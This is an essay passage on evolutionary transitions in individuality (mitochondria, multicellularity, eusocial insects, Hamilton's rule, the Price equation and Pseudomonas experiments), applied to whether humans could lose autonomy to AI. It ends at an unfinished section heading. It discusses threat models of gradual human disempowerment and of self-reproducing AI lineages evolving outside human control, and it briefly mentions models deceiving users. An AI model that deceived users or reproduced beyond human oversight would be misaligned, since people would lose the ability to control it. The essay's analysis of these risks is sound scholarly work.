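# How component organisms lose autonomy in evolutionary transitions, and what that implies for human disempowerment

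## What an evolutionary transition is and what its components lose

An evolutionary transition in individuality (a "transition" for short) is a change after which organisms that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger organism. This has happened several times. Free-living microbes became the mitochondria inside other cells, single cells became the tissues of animals and plants, and solitary insects became the workers of beehives and ant nests. The smaller unit (a cell, a mitochondrion, a worker) is called a component, and the larger individual it belongs to is called the whole.

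Biologists mostly study evolutionary transitions to learn how complex organisms arose. The components of those organisms also lost independence, which raises the question of whether people could lose theirs to artificial intelligence. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) argued that people and AI devices could go through a transition together. Other researchers expect no merger, but worry that people could lose influence over the economy and the state as AI systems take over the work that made people necessary. Whether the biology is relevant to that worry depends on how components lost their independence in the cases biologists know well.

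John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the subject its modern form in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their criterion is that units that could replicate by themselves before the transition can replicate only inside a larger unit afterwards. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call this mutual dependence and add a second condition, that so little conflict remains inside the group that one can treat it as a single organism with a single interest in reproducing.

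Many cooperative groups don't meet both conditions for a transition, which are that members depend on each other and have little conflict. The cells of some slime molds meet neither. They live alone for many generations and gather into a stalked, spore-bearing body only in harsh conditions, and cells that contribute less than their share can prosper. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeding females can still reproduce without the helpers. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers depend on each other but have too much conflict. According to West and colleagues, humans also meet neither condition.

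Researchers disagree about whether humans have undergone such a transition. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, keeps "societies with natural language" in his revised list of major transitions. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduced a journal issue on whether human society has become, or is becoming, a higher-order individual. They describe the field as still largely speculative, and they chose to close the issue with an article by Daniel McShea, who doubts that this has happened or will soon.

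### Three cases

Animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells. The eukaryotic cell arose when one microbe, an archaeon, took in another, a bacterium, and the two lineages stayed together. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release usable energy from food. A mitochondrion still divides and carries a remnant of bacterial DNA, but it multiplies only inside its host cell. It reaches the next generation only if the host does, in most animals through the mother's egg.

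A multicellular body begins with one cell whose daughters stay attached after division. According to West and colleagues, multicellular life that cannot go back to single cells has evolved only in lineages whose groups form this way, including animals, fungi, green plants, and the red and brown algae. Where separate cells crawl together instead, as in slime molds, the organisms have always been multicellular for only part of their lives. In an animal body, a few cells, the germ line, give rise to eggs and sperm. The lines of all the other cells end when the body dies.

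Advanced insect societies, which biologists call eusocial, begin when offspring stay in the nest and help their mother raise more young. In honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites, the helpers have become a separate caste whose bodies differ from the queen's from early development onwards. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) traces such castes back to colonies founded by a single female that had mated with one male. Honeybee queens today mate with many males, but that behaviour evolved later.

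The biologist David Queller divided evolutionary transitions into two types. Fraternal transitions join relatives of the same kind, such as the cells in a body or the sisters in an ant colony. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners of different kinds, such as a host cell and a mitochondrion. "Egalitarian" means that both partners continue to reproduce, not that they have equal power. Relatives start out alike, so they benefit first from greater numbers and later from division of labour, while partners of different species can do different things from the start. According to Szathmáry, the main restraint on conflict is kinship in fraternal transitions and fairness in reproduction in egalitarian ones.

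People and AI systems are very unlike each other. Rainey therefore thinks that humans are very unlikely to become eusocial like honeybees, but that an egalitarian transition between people and AI is quite possible.

### Selection on groups, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

It is not obvious how evolution could produce a component that gives up reproducing. Natural selection works on anything that varies, reproduces and passes its traits to its offspring, so long as the variation affects how many offspring it leaves. Individual organisms meet these conditions, and groups sometimes do, as in Rainey's example of the honeybee. Hives differ, they produce new hives, and a new hive resembles the old one because its bees descend from the old hive's queen. Selection therefore acts on hives. It also acts on bees, on the cells inside each bee, and on the mitochondria inside each cell, and it can favour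 different traits at different levels. In cancer, for example, a cell with a mutation that removes the limits on division outgrows its neighbours, and the animal may die.

Selection on groups can favour a trait even when it becomes less common within every group. Suppose one group of ten has eight helpers and two non-helpers, and another has two helpers and eight non-helpers. Helping benefits everyone in the group but reduces each helper's own offspring by one. In the first group, each helper leaves three offspring and each non-helper four; in the second, each helper leaves one and each non-helper two. The share of helpers falls from 80 to 75 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 11 per cent in the second. Across both groups, however, it rises from 50 to 52 per cent, because the first group left 32 offspring and the second only 18.

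Non-helpers keep increasing their share of each group, so the rise in helpers will not last if the groups stay as they are. It lasts if new groups keep forming in which helpers are mostly with other helpers. This happens most often when groups consist of relatives.

Relatedness, written *r*, measures how far two individuals share genes beyond the population average. It usually lies between 0 and 1. Members of a clone, such as the cells of one body, have a relatedness of 1. Parents and offspring have 0.5, as do full siblings in most species, half-siblings have 0.25, and two individuals picked at random have 0. William Hamilton used the measure in 1964 to work out when a costly act of help can spread. The condition, Hamilton's rule, is

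*rB* − *C* > 0

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is the relatedness between the two. Suppose an insect gives up two offspring of her own and thereby enables her full sister to raise six more than the sister would have raised alone. Then *rB* − *C* is 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, and genes that incline insects to such help will spread. If the recipient is only a half-sister, the sum is 0.25 × 6 − 2 = −0.5, and the same genes will dwindle. Between members of a clone, help pays as soon as the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

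In the insect transitions, the helper usually raises her mother's young instead of her own, so she gains siblings and loses offspring. Bourke writes Hamilton's rule for this case with a separate relatedness for each. If the mother has only one mate for life, the helper's relatedness to siblings and to offspring is on average the same, 0.5, and the two terms cancel. Selection then favours helping whenever the helper gains more siblings than she loses offspring. The terms also cancel in a clone, where both are 1. This partly explains why the fraternal transitions started from clones and from pairs that mated for life.

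*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke 2014) collected twelve field studies with enough data to estimate all three quantities in the rule. In ten of them, helpers had fewer offspring of their own because they helped. The rule held in five of those ten, including helping at the nest in white-fronted bee-eaters and joint courtship display in wild turkeys. In three more, it held in some years or group sizes but not others. In one paper wasp species, for example, it failed in a drought year for females that joined another female's nest. One case was neutral, and in the last, a halictid bee, the workers seemed to lose on balance, possibly because queens manipulated them into helping. This is decent support from a small sample. Most of these animals could still have bred alone, so the studies are better evidence about how helping starts than about how it becomes irreversible.

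Biologists have long argued about how general Hamilton's rule is, because the effects of help are not always additive. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) proposes to settle the argument with a family of nested rules, each suited to a different way fitness can depend on social behaviour. The simple form is enough to explain why kinship matters in fraternal transitions.

Kinship does not explain the eukaryotic cell. A bacterium and its host have a relatedness of zero, so however much the host gains, the bacterium does not benefit through shared genes. West and colleagues explain that a shared line of descent can take the place of kinship. If a bacterium passes only from a host to that host's offspring, it multiplies when the host multiplies, so it helps itself by helping the host.

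### Three kinds of autonomy

"Loss of autonomy" covers several different losses. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, separate the ability to keep a working body going from the ability to found a lineage that evolves. A mule has only the first ability, and a virus, which borrows its host's working body, has only the second. These abilities correspond to functional autonomy, the ability to survive alone, and reproductive autonomy, the ability to reproduce alone. A comparison with people also requires decision autonomy, the ability to govern one's own behaviour. A cell has decision autonomy if its own state plays a large part in determining what it does next, which doesn't require thought.

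Three components show how unevenly these losses fall.

| Component | Reproductive autonomy | Functional autonomy | Decision autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee worker | Mostly lost: she cannot mate, but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males | Partly kept: she can fly, feed and defend herself, but does not last long away from the colony | Largely kept: she finds her way and picks flowers with nobody in charge of her |
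| Liver cell | Lost: it can divide, but its line ends with the body | Lost: it needs the blood supply, or a laboratory dish that replaces it | Narrow: signals from the body largely settle whether it divides, rests or dies |
| Mitochondrion | Lost: it divides only inside a host cell | Lost: most of the genes it needs are now in the host's nucleus | Very little: proteins that the host makes control much of its activity, including its division |

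The components in the table can't be ranked on a single scale of lost autonomy. A worker bee has almost no chance of having offspring, but she still controls most of her daily activity. A liver cell has much less freedom of action than the bee, yet it carries a nearly complete copy of the body's genes, which a mitochondrion does not. The genes a component keeps affect what autonomy it can regain. Tasmanian devils suffer from a cancer whose cells spread from one animal to another and outlive the body they came from. Wilmsen and Kost class these cells with viruses because the cells have a lineage of their own again but still need a devil to live in.

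A person in a modern city would fit awkwardly as a fourth row. She has kept her reproductive autonomy, in the sense that she can have children whether or not her city or employer reproduces. She lost much of her functional autonomy long before AI, since hardly anyone in an industrial country could feed, clothe and heat themselves unaided. Most of what people now fear losing to AI is either decision autonomy or influence over the whole they belong to, which none of the three kinds of autonomy quite covers.

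### Gradual disempowerment and the test for a counterpart

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the roles that made people necessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in contrast to the sudden AI takeover that most writing on AI risk describes. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. They expect competition to push firms and governments to replace people with more capable AI, which would weaken both human control and the need for people. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, without any AI system having plotted this. *Why do we need social singularity?*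 (2026) objects to the mechanisms in two such scenarios, including this one, and notes that accounts of this kind all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The resemblance to a transition is easy to see, but similar comparisons have a poor record. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian sociologist, built much of his theory on the idea that society is an organism. Carmel and colleagues list features that suggest this, such as division of labour, hierarchies and transport systems, and add that later debate largely brought the idea into disrepute.

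A development in human reliance on AI is a counterpart of a biological mechanism only if the two share a cause (what starts the change), a process (the steps by which the component changes) and a result (what the component can no longer do at the end). If only one or two of these match, the comparison holds in part, and we should expect predictions to fail where the two differ.

Spencer's kind of analogy does badly on this test. Roads carry food to households much as blood vessels carry sugar and oxygen to cells. But blood vessels evolved because bodies with better circulation left more offspring, and the cells of a body, being clones, had no competing genetic interests. Roads exist because governments and merchants wanted to move goods and soldiers. Vessels grow in every embryo under an inherited programme, whereas people plan roads, argue about them and pay for them. A cell soon dies without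 a blood supply, while a household that moves away from the road has a harder life but its members survive and raise children. Because the cause, process and result all differ, the likeness gives no reason to expect that people who depend on roads will lose autonomy as cells did.

The test should require the same causal pattern but allow some difference in materials. If the cause had to be a change in gene frequency, nothing that happens within a few decades of AI use could pass, whatever the evidence showed. One such causal pattern might be that wholes that do without a component outcompete wholes that keep it. Genes can carry a pattern like that from one generation to the next, but it is an open question whether company practices can.

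A case can also pass the test for a single mechanism and still fall far short of a transition. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, people and AI could form a new individual only if the combined systems varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination. People could lose abilities or influence in the same way as some component did without any such combination forming.

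Even a sound comparison can mislead through its choice of cases. The mitochondrion and the honeybee are famous because their transitions were completed, and a reader who knows only them may mistake every close dependence for an early stage of fusion. West and colleagues stress that many cooperative groups are not on the way to a transition. Unlike bacteria, people can also foresee where an arrangement is heading and pass laws against it, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time.

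The other reason is that losing autonomy can harm a person. Biologists tend to describe transitions from the perspective of the whole, which makes them look like successes. A press release about work by Rainey and Michel Hochberg, carried by the German science news service idw, says that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but "ultimately gave rise to more complex and stable forms of organisation". That is true, and for mitochondria and liver cells there is no harm to weigh against it, because as far as anyone knows a cell has no welfare. (Whether a bee has any is less clear.) But a person who can no longer earn a living or influence a government is worse off, however stable the society around her.

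## How selection moves from components to the whole, and whether it could act on people joined with AI

Cells became parts of bodies because selection on bodies came to outweigh selection on cells. People could become parts of a larger unit in the same way only if selection on that unit outweighed what individuals gain by looking after themselves. Biologists have a standard way to compare selection on groups with selection within them, and in a few of their experiments selection on groups was stronger.

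### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price worked out an equation that splits evolutionary change into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to changes inside them. Take several groups of equal size. Let *z* be the share of cooperators in a group, and let *w* be the group's growth, meaning its membership after one round divided by its membership before. The change in the overall share of cooperators is then

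Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

A bar and E both mean an average over the groups, and Δ*z* is the change in the share of cooperators inside one group. The covariance term measures selection between groups, because Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if groups with more cooperators grow more. The E term measures the average change inside groups, with more weight on fast-growing groups.

Suppose there are two groups of 100, and cooperators lose ground in both:

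| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Members after | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Share of cooperators after | 75% | 16% | 51.4% |

Average growth is 1.25. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, (1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/2 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing this by 1.25 gives a gain of 6 percentage points from selection between groups. The change inside the groups is (1.5 × −0.05 + 1 × −0.04)/2 = −0.0575, and dividing by 1.25 gives a loss of 4.6 points. Cooperators therefore gain 1.4 points overall.

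If both groups had grown equally, the covariance would have been zero and cooperators would have fallen to 45.5 per cent. Given these losses within the groups, group A has to outgrow group B by 36 per cent to keep cooperators at 50 per cent.

The covariance is also zero if the groups have the same share of cooperators. If both had started with 50 per cent, group A could have grown tenfold and selection between groups would still not have favoured cooperators. So selection moves up to the whole when something keeps groups different from one another and the members of each group similar, as starting every group from a single cell does.

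The equation describes the change without identifying its cause, so the figures would be the same if group A merely had better soil. It also doesn't define what makes a group successful. In the example, success means having more members, but a group can gain members forever without producing another group. A beehive also succeeds by sending out swarms that become new hives. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, treat these two kinds of success as stages. At first, groups affect only how well their members do, which is potentially unstable, and a transition takes place as the groups themselves begin to reproduce. Firms and states clearly affect how well their members do, but it is much less clear whether they reproduce.

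### Scaffolds

A group cannot be a unit of selection until it reproduces. But group reproduction is complicated, and biologists would normally explain such a complicated trait by selection. Rainey points out that explaining it by selection on groups would make group reproduction the cause of its own evolution.

His solution is a scaffold, an outside condition that makes groups vary, reproduce and inherit before they can do so by themselves. He imagines a pond full of single-celled microbes that need oxygen. They use up the oxygen in the water, so a cell does much better at the surface, but it needs a reed to hold on to there. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a floating mat. The reeds stand far enough apart that the mats never merge, so the mats can differ. Eventually a mat grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts over and settles on the empty reed. The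 new mat resembles the one its founder came from.

None of these cells can form an organism, but the spacing of the reeds gives the mats variation, reproduction and heredity. Selection now acts over both the time a cell takes to divide and the much longer time a mat takes to be replaced. Cells that divide fast but build a flimsy mat are lost when it sinks. Cells that divide more slowly because they put resources into the glue holding the mat together can leave more descendants in the long run. Rainey expects that after enough rounds the mats would evolve their own ways of reproducing and could do without the reeds.

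He also reports an experiment that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell carried out on partners that differ from each other. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were genetically identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They filled 60 small wells in a plastic plate with equal mixtures of the two, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. The communities in the other 30 wells died out. In one set of lines they chose the wells closest to yellow, and in a control set they chose at random.

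Green cells grow slightly faster than red ones, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every community in the random lines. The communities in the selected lines were still yellow, so selection on wells had overcome selection on cells.

The result is clear, but the researchers supplied everything that made a well resemble an organism: its walls, its offspring and the standard that decided whether it survived. Heredity was also poor, because a sample of 100 cells from a perfectly balanced well will contain between 40 and 60 green cells about 95 per cent of the time, and green's faster growth then shifts the mixture further. Rainey argues that a mutant red cell that interacted with green cells in a way that steadied the ratio would spread, because its communities would more often produce yellow offspring. Such interactions do evolve in a mathematical model by his group, and they keep working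 after the scaffold is removed. The experiment demonstrates selection on communities, but the evidence that communities can take over their own inheritance comes from the model.

### Bacteria with a life cycle

Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues built a laboratory version of the reed pond, with glass vials in place of reeds, and published the results in 2014. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment and describe its design in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*.

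In a vial of unshaken broth, *Pseudomonas* soon uses up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants that overproduce cellulose stick together in a mat at the top, where there is air. Making cellulose takes energy, so mutants that have stopped making it spread through the mat. They add nothing to its strength, and in time it collapses. Because these mutants can swim, the researchers used them to seed the next mat, somewhat as eggs and sperm do for an animal.

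Each cycle began with one type of mat-forming cell in a fresh vial. After six days, the mat had to be intact and to have produced swimming cells. The researchers then moved the swimmers to a new vial and gave them three days to produce mat-formers again, one of which founded the next generation. A line that failed at any step died out, and a surviving line chosen at random took its place.

After ten generations a single line had replaced all the others, thanks to a kind of genetic switch. A mutation had damaged a DNA-repair gene, which made copying errors common in a run of seven identical DNA letters inside a gene that controls cellulose. Adding or dropping a letter turned cellulose production off, and a later error could turn it back on. The damage raised the cell's mutation rate generally, but it also made switching between mat and swimmer reliable, which the whole line needed to survive.

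Doulcier and colleagues then ran the winning line for ten more cycles beside a copy whose switch they had removed by restoring the repair gene. They put 48 cultures of each in standard vials and 48 in wide ones. In the first cycle, 40 of the 96 mats in wide vials collapsed, compared with 3 of 96 in standard vials. Lines with the switch died out less often than lines without it in both kinds of vial. In the wide vials, the lines without it nearly went extinct, and all their survivors at the end descended from a single second-generation culture. A new switch, which depended on another repair gene, had evolved among the lines that had lost the old one.

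Hammerschmidt's group also compared 14 evolved lines with 15 ancestral ones. The evolved collectives did better over a full life cycle when competing with an ancestral strain. But their cells seemed to do worse, since the collectives contained fewer cells and those cells competed less well in broth.

This fitted a theory, associated with the biologist Richard Michod, that a transition "decouples" the fitness of the group (its success in leaving descendants) from that of its members. On this view, the components hand over their fitness to the whole, and people could easily describe their fears about AI in the same way. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) showed that the theory can't be literally true. Hammerschmidt and Rainey co-wrote the paper, so it partly corrects their own earlier reading.

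However, the experiment measured collectives over a whole life cycle and cells over only part of one. Suppose an ancestral mat holds 1,000 cells and leaves one daughter mat per cycle, while an evolved mat holds 600 cells and leaves two. Within a single cycle, the evolved cells seem less successful because each mat has fewer of them. But after five cycles, one evolved mat has become 32 mats with 19,200 cells in total, while the ancestral line still has 1,000 cells. Over the same period, the evolved cells and their collectives have both multiplied 32-fold. Bourrat and colleagues prove that cells and collectives do equally well whenever the sizes of collectives settle into a stable distribution and both are measured over the same period.

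Bourrat and colleagues describe the change in the cells in terms of traits. Early in a transition, cells give up one ability for another, such as rapid division for staying together. Later the lineage may evolve a way around the trade-off and get more of both, which its free-living ancestors could not do. They propose treating this escape from the trade-off as a marker that a transition is happening.

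They are less satisfied with a refined version of the older theory, which relies on estimating how well a cell would do if the group had no effect on it. Biologists have not agreed on how to measure this. The estimate is still closer to the meaning of "loss of autonomy" than a count of descendants, because a component's lineage can flourish while the component loses the ability to live alone. A large and prosperous human population would therefore not prove that people had kept their autonomy.

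### The proposal that people and AI could form one individual

Rainey (2023) first considers whether whole societies could become units of selection, as hives are. Societies differ, and one can expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. The winning society spreads without leaving offspring societies that resemble it. In principle, a ruthless authority could assign people to closed groups, forbid migration, and split any group that met some target. He finds it hard to see how anyone could keep that up, and he sees a negligible chance that the groups would come to maintain the system themselves, because individuals would gain too much by breaking costly rules.

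A person paired with an AI device is a much easier case, because the person already reproduces and the device's contents can be copied. Rainey thinks it would be enough to have one rule requiring that every child receive a device loaded with what the parents' device has learned. The pairs would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection could act on them. A weak form of this already exists, since parents hand down phones along with their apps and subscriptions. At first only the device would depend fully on its partner, but Rainey expects selection on the pairs to quickly make the dependence mutual.

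One could say the same of a hammer, which also affects how people fare and passes from parent to child. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, but says that a hammer hardly responds to its owner, whereas an AI system learns from a person and changes what that person does next, so each can adapt to the other. He worries that governments or religious groups would interfere with what parents pass to their children, and could use it to steer behaviour.

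In a 2025 opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg made a broader claim. They ask readers to imagine an AI system that is spread through the world's institutions and doesn't reproduce, but acts as a unit and adjusts its own code in response to what happens (the passage is reprinted in Bownds's 2025 blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Such a system could advise people and mediate between them until it became "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). People would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*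 (2025). As early signs, the institute lists AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. Such influence is still far from joint reproduction.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more careful about that gap. "Autogenic" refers to transitions in which the new part comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from people, and doesn't join from outside as the ancestor of the mitochondrion did. He distinguishes three routes:

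- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Companies retrain and update such systems, which keep what they have learned and change the conditions under which people live and have children. Selection on people changes, but the combination of people and AI leaves no offspring.
- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Independent AI lineages would vary and evolve, and could enter partnerships with people like those between species. The partners' interests could diverge, so the partnership would need ways to restrain conflict.
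- **AI that children inherit from their parents.** This is the device scenario of 2023, and Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

Rainey adds that selection could act on firms. Businesses are separate, differ from one another and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a portable AI system stored a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people to work with it, creating a daughter firm that resembled its parent. Competition would then favour the kinds of firm that produced the most daughters, and he thinks such firms would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines.

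In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that one reason this hasn't happened yet is that training people and transferring a structure are expensive. AI agents that learn on the job and can be copied would remove much of the cost. The argument is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary.

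Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in control. In the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon's side became the nucleus, and the mitochondrion came under its control. Having made AI would not protect people, because selection on a combined individual does not depend on where its parts came from.

The argument holds if a combined individual ever forms, but the example supports only part of it. Biologists do not know whether the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. If the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, the partner that started the merger did end up in control. The example shows that partners can end up with very unequal control, but it is little help in predicting which one will have more. Contagious cancers like that of Tasmanian devils, which Rainey discusses in the same paper, are better evidence that producing something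 gives no protection from it, since they live at the expense of the species that produced them.

### Joint inheritance

Rainey places today's large language models on the route where AI persists without reproducing, so by his criterion they don't form a new individual with the people who use them. This leaves open whether they could start to.

For selection to act on pairs of people and AI, the pairs must differ, and the pair a child forms with an AI must resemble the parents' pairs more than it resembles other people's. Current AI services meet both conditions poorly because one model serves millions of people. If two families use the same model, the model cannot be the reason one of them has more grandchildren. In terms of the Price equation, the AI does not vary between them, so growth cannot covary with it.

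Companies also replace their models within months. At two replacements a year, a company would replace its model 56 times in a human generation of 28 years. The model a daughter uses at 30 descends from the company's earlier models and from data pooled across many users, and hardly at all from how her parents used theirs. By contrast, she inherits her mitochondria from her mother with few if any changes. The AI model is more like a shared environment, such as a road network or a school curriculum, which changes for everybody at about the same time.

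The material that builds up around the model does differ between users. It includes stored conversations, preferences and the notes an assistant keeps about its owner. If children took this material over, and it survived each change of model, there would be some joint inheritance. But the material would also have to affect how many children people had, and in the same direction for many generations. Rainey argues plausibly that devices influence reproduction, because people use them to find partners and look after their health, but he cites no measurement showing that children inherit differences between families' devices.

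Growing dependence on AI would not show that a person and an AI system had become one individual, either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, asks what would make the two a single thinking individual, which is a separate question from whether they evolve as one. Shi ranks the possibilities on five levels, from the use of a tool to a shared store of memories that both partners maintain and revise. Help with organising information is common today, stable routines between a person and an AI system are emerging, and nobody has established the highest level. A navigation system, for example, can become indispensable to a driver and still be an external aid. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Hochberg co-wrote, likewise describes people and AI as keeping distinct agencies even when they are tightly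 coupled. Griesemer and Shavit doubt that heritable variation would be enough even if such pairs had it, and suspect that people would also have to find a sense of community with AI.

AI might instead evolve on its own and become a partner to people later. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They fear the ecosystem scenarios. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, their main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under complete and centralised human control.

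The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is exaggerated. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that AI systems have been domesticated throughout their existence. In his view, a gene has something like an interest because its future numbers depend on its effects, whereas a deployed model's future copies do not depend at all on whether it deceives a user. That claim about models is too strong. Companies look at how people respond to a model when they decide what to build next, so its behaviour in use can affect its successors. But this is selection by a breeder, which supports Boudry's comparison of AI with dogs better than a comparison with wild animals. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Boudry would also ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, and *The Selfish Machine*, his earlier paper with Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent systems reproducing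 without supervision could be a grave danger.

None of this rules out a combined individual in the distant future. Particular AI systems would have to stay tied to particular families or organisations for a long time, and AI services today move people between models far too quickly for that.

### How long selection would take

Even a perfect scaffold would leave the question of speed. Suppose a genetic trait made people better suited to living with AI, and its carriers left 5 per cent more descendants than others in each generation. That is strong selection by the standards of human evolution. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which is the odds of picking a carrier at random, then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. To go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

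ln(9,801) / ln(1.05) ≈ 188

or about 190. At 28 years per generation this takes over 5,000 years.

Now suppose, for example, that the odds of a randomly chosen firm leaving most decisions to AI grow by 50 per cent a year. The same formula gives ln(9,801) / ln(1.5) ≈ 23 years, less than one human generation.

The 50 per cent annual advantage is an assumption. At 10 per cent the change would take 96 years, and at 100 per cent about 13. Genetic change is slower both because its assumed advantage is smaller and because people take so long to reproduce. Even with a 50 per cent advantage, a genetic trait would need 23 generations, which is more than 600 years. In practice an advantage would not stay constant, because new kinds of firm often run out of suitable markets and rivals respond. But no plausible adjustment would shorten the genetic process to the decades in which people are likely to settle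 how they will live with AI.

Firms have a further advantage in speed, because they can change without dying. A gene spreads only as fast as its carriers out-reproduce others, while a firm can adopt a competitor's practice next month and pass it on to every branch. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much difference this kind of inheritance makes. Individuals in their model choose between two actions. In each generation, chance decides which action succeeds, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it splits its members in proportion to the chances of success. For example, if one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a lineage that splits evenly grows about 18 per cent less per generation than one that splits 80 to 20.

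Lo and Zhao then changed the environment and asked how fast a population recovers. If behaviour is fixed at birth, selection has to spread the individuals who already have the best behaviour, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the population can recover even if it starts with no such individuals. Recovery is faster still if individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This ranking holds only if learning is effective enough.

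Lo and Zhao's model heavily simplifies AI agents, but the copying of business practices also combines learning with inheritance, and it has the same weakness. When Lo and Zhao gave the agents a wrong target, more search led them to the wrong behaviour sooner, and selection on real outcomes corrected the error only slowly. Firms that copy whatever seems to be working for their rivals could likewise hand decisions to AI much faster than anyone finds out whether doing so is profitable.

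### Do firms and states reproduce?

Firms mostly don't reproduce. A successful firm usually gets bigger, and others imitate it. A fast-food chain grows by adding restaurants, much as a body adds cells. Each new restaurant closely resembles the old ones, but head office opens it, and a restaurant that does well does not found others. Employees who leave a firm to start a competitor come closer to reproducing it because they take its practices with them, but they also borrow from every other firm they know.

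Portable AI systems could make copying more exact, as Rainey and Schönfeldt expect, but they would not necessarily produce family lines of firms. If a firm's routines are easy to copy into a daughter firm, they are also easy for unrelated firms to buy, license or steal. The more freely routines spread, the less distinctive a firm's resemblance to its parent becomes. When a supplier updates a model that thousands of firms use, it changes them all at once, which removes differences that selection could have acted on. Evidence that firms had begun to reproduce in the evolutionary sense would have to show that daughter firms resembled their parents more than they resembled the rest of the industry, and that this resemblance affected how many daughters they founded.

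A daughter firm would hire people from the general labour market, so selection among firms would act on the firms' practices without affecting people's reproductive autonomy. Such selection could still reduce people's decision autonomy by changing whom firms hire and what they allow employees to decide.

Growth and imitation among firms are enough to reduce the share of decisions that people make. In a simple example, two firms have equal output, but people make 80 per cent of the decisions in one and 20 per cent in the other. If the more automated firm grows by half and the other stays the same size, the human share of decisions, weighted by output, falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If the other firm also imitates it by cutting its own human share to 60 per cent, the overall share falls to 36 per cent. Under the Price equation, growth accounts for 6 points of this 14-point drop and imitation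 for 8.

Among cooperating cells, these two terms usually have opposite signs because selection within the group works against selection between groups, and this is why transitions are hard. Among firms, growth and imitation can both push the same way, so resistance has to come from somewhere else, such as employees who defend their role, customers who prefer to deal with people, or laws.

States are further from reproducing than firms are. There are only about 200 of them, they seldom die, and a new one may appear only after a war or the break-up of an empire. Former colonies often kept the law and administration of the power that had ruled them, which is a kind of inheritance. But no state prevailed over its rivals by leaving more daughter states, and so few states form or die that selection would have little effect. States change mainly by copying one another, often under military or economic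 pressure. A government that hands its administration to AI because a rival has done so is imitating, and a later government can reverse the decision as long as it still has people who know how to do the work.

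## How conflict among components is suppressed

Competition among components can ruin a whole, as a tumour can kill an animal. A honeybee colony would also fail if every worker laid eggs and none gathered food. Some arrangements prevent such competition by leaving components little to gain at each other's expense. Where components could still gain, other members of the group may stop them, for instance by eating a worker's eggs. Biologists call this policing, and it is more relevant to people than prevention because people's interests will never coincide as closely as those of the cells in one body.

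Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, reviewed cooperation at every scale, from the genes in a genome to partnerships between species, and found some form of enforcement at each. They suspect that biologists underrate enforcement because the most effective enforcement is the hardest to see.

### Preventing conflict

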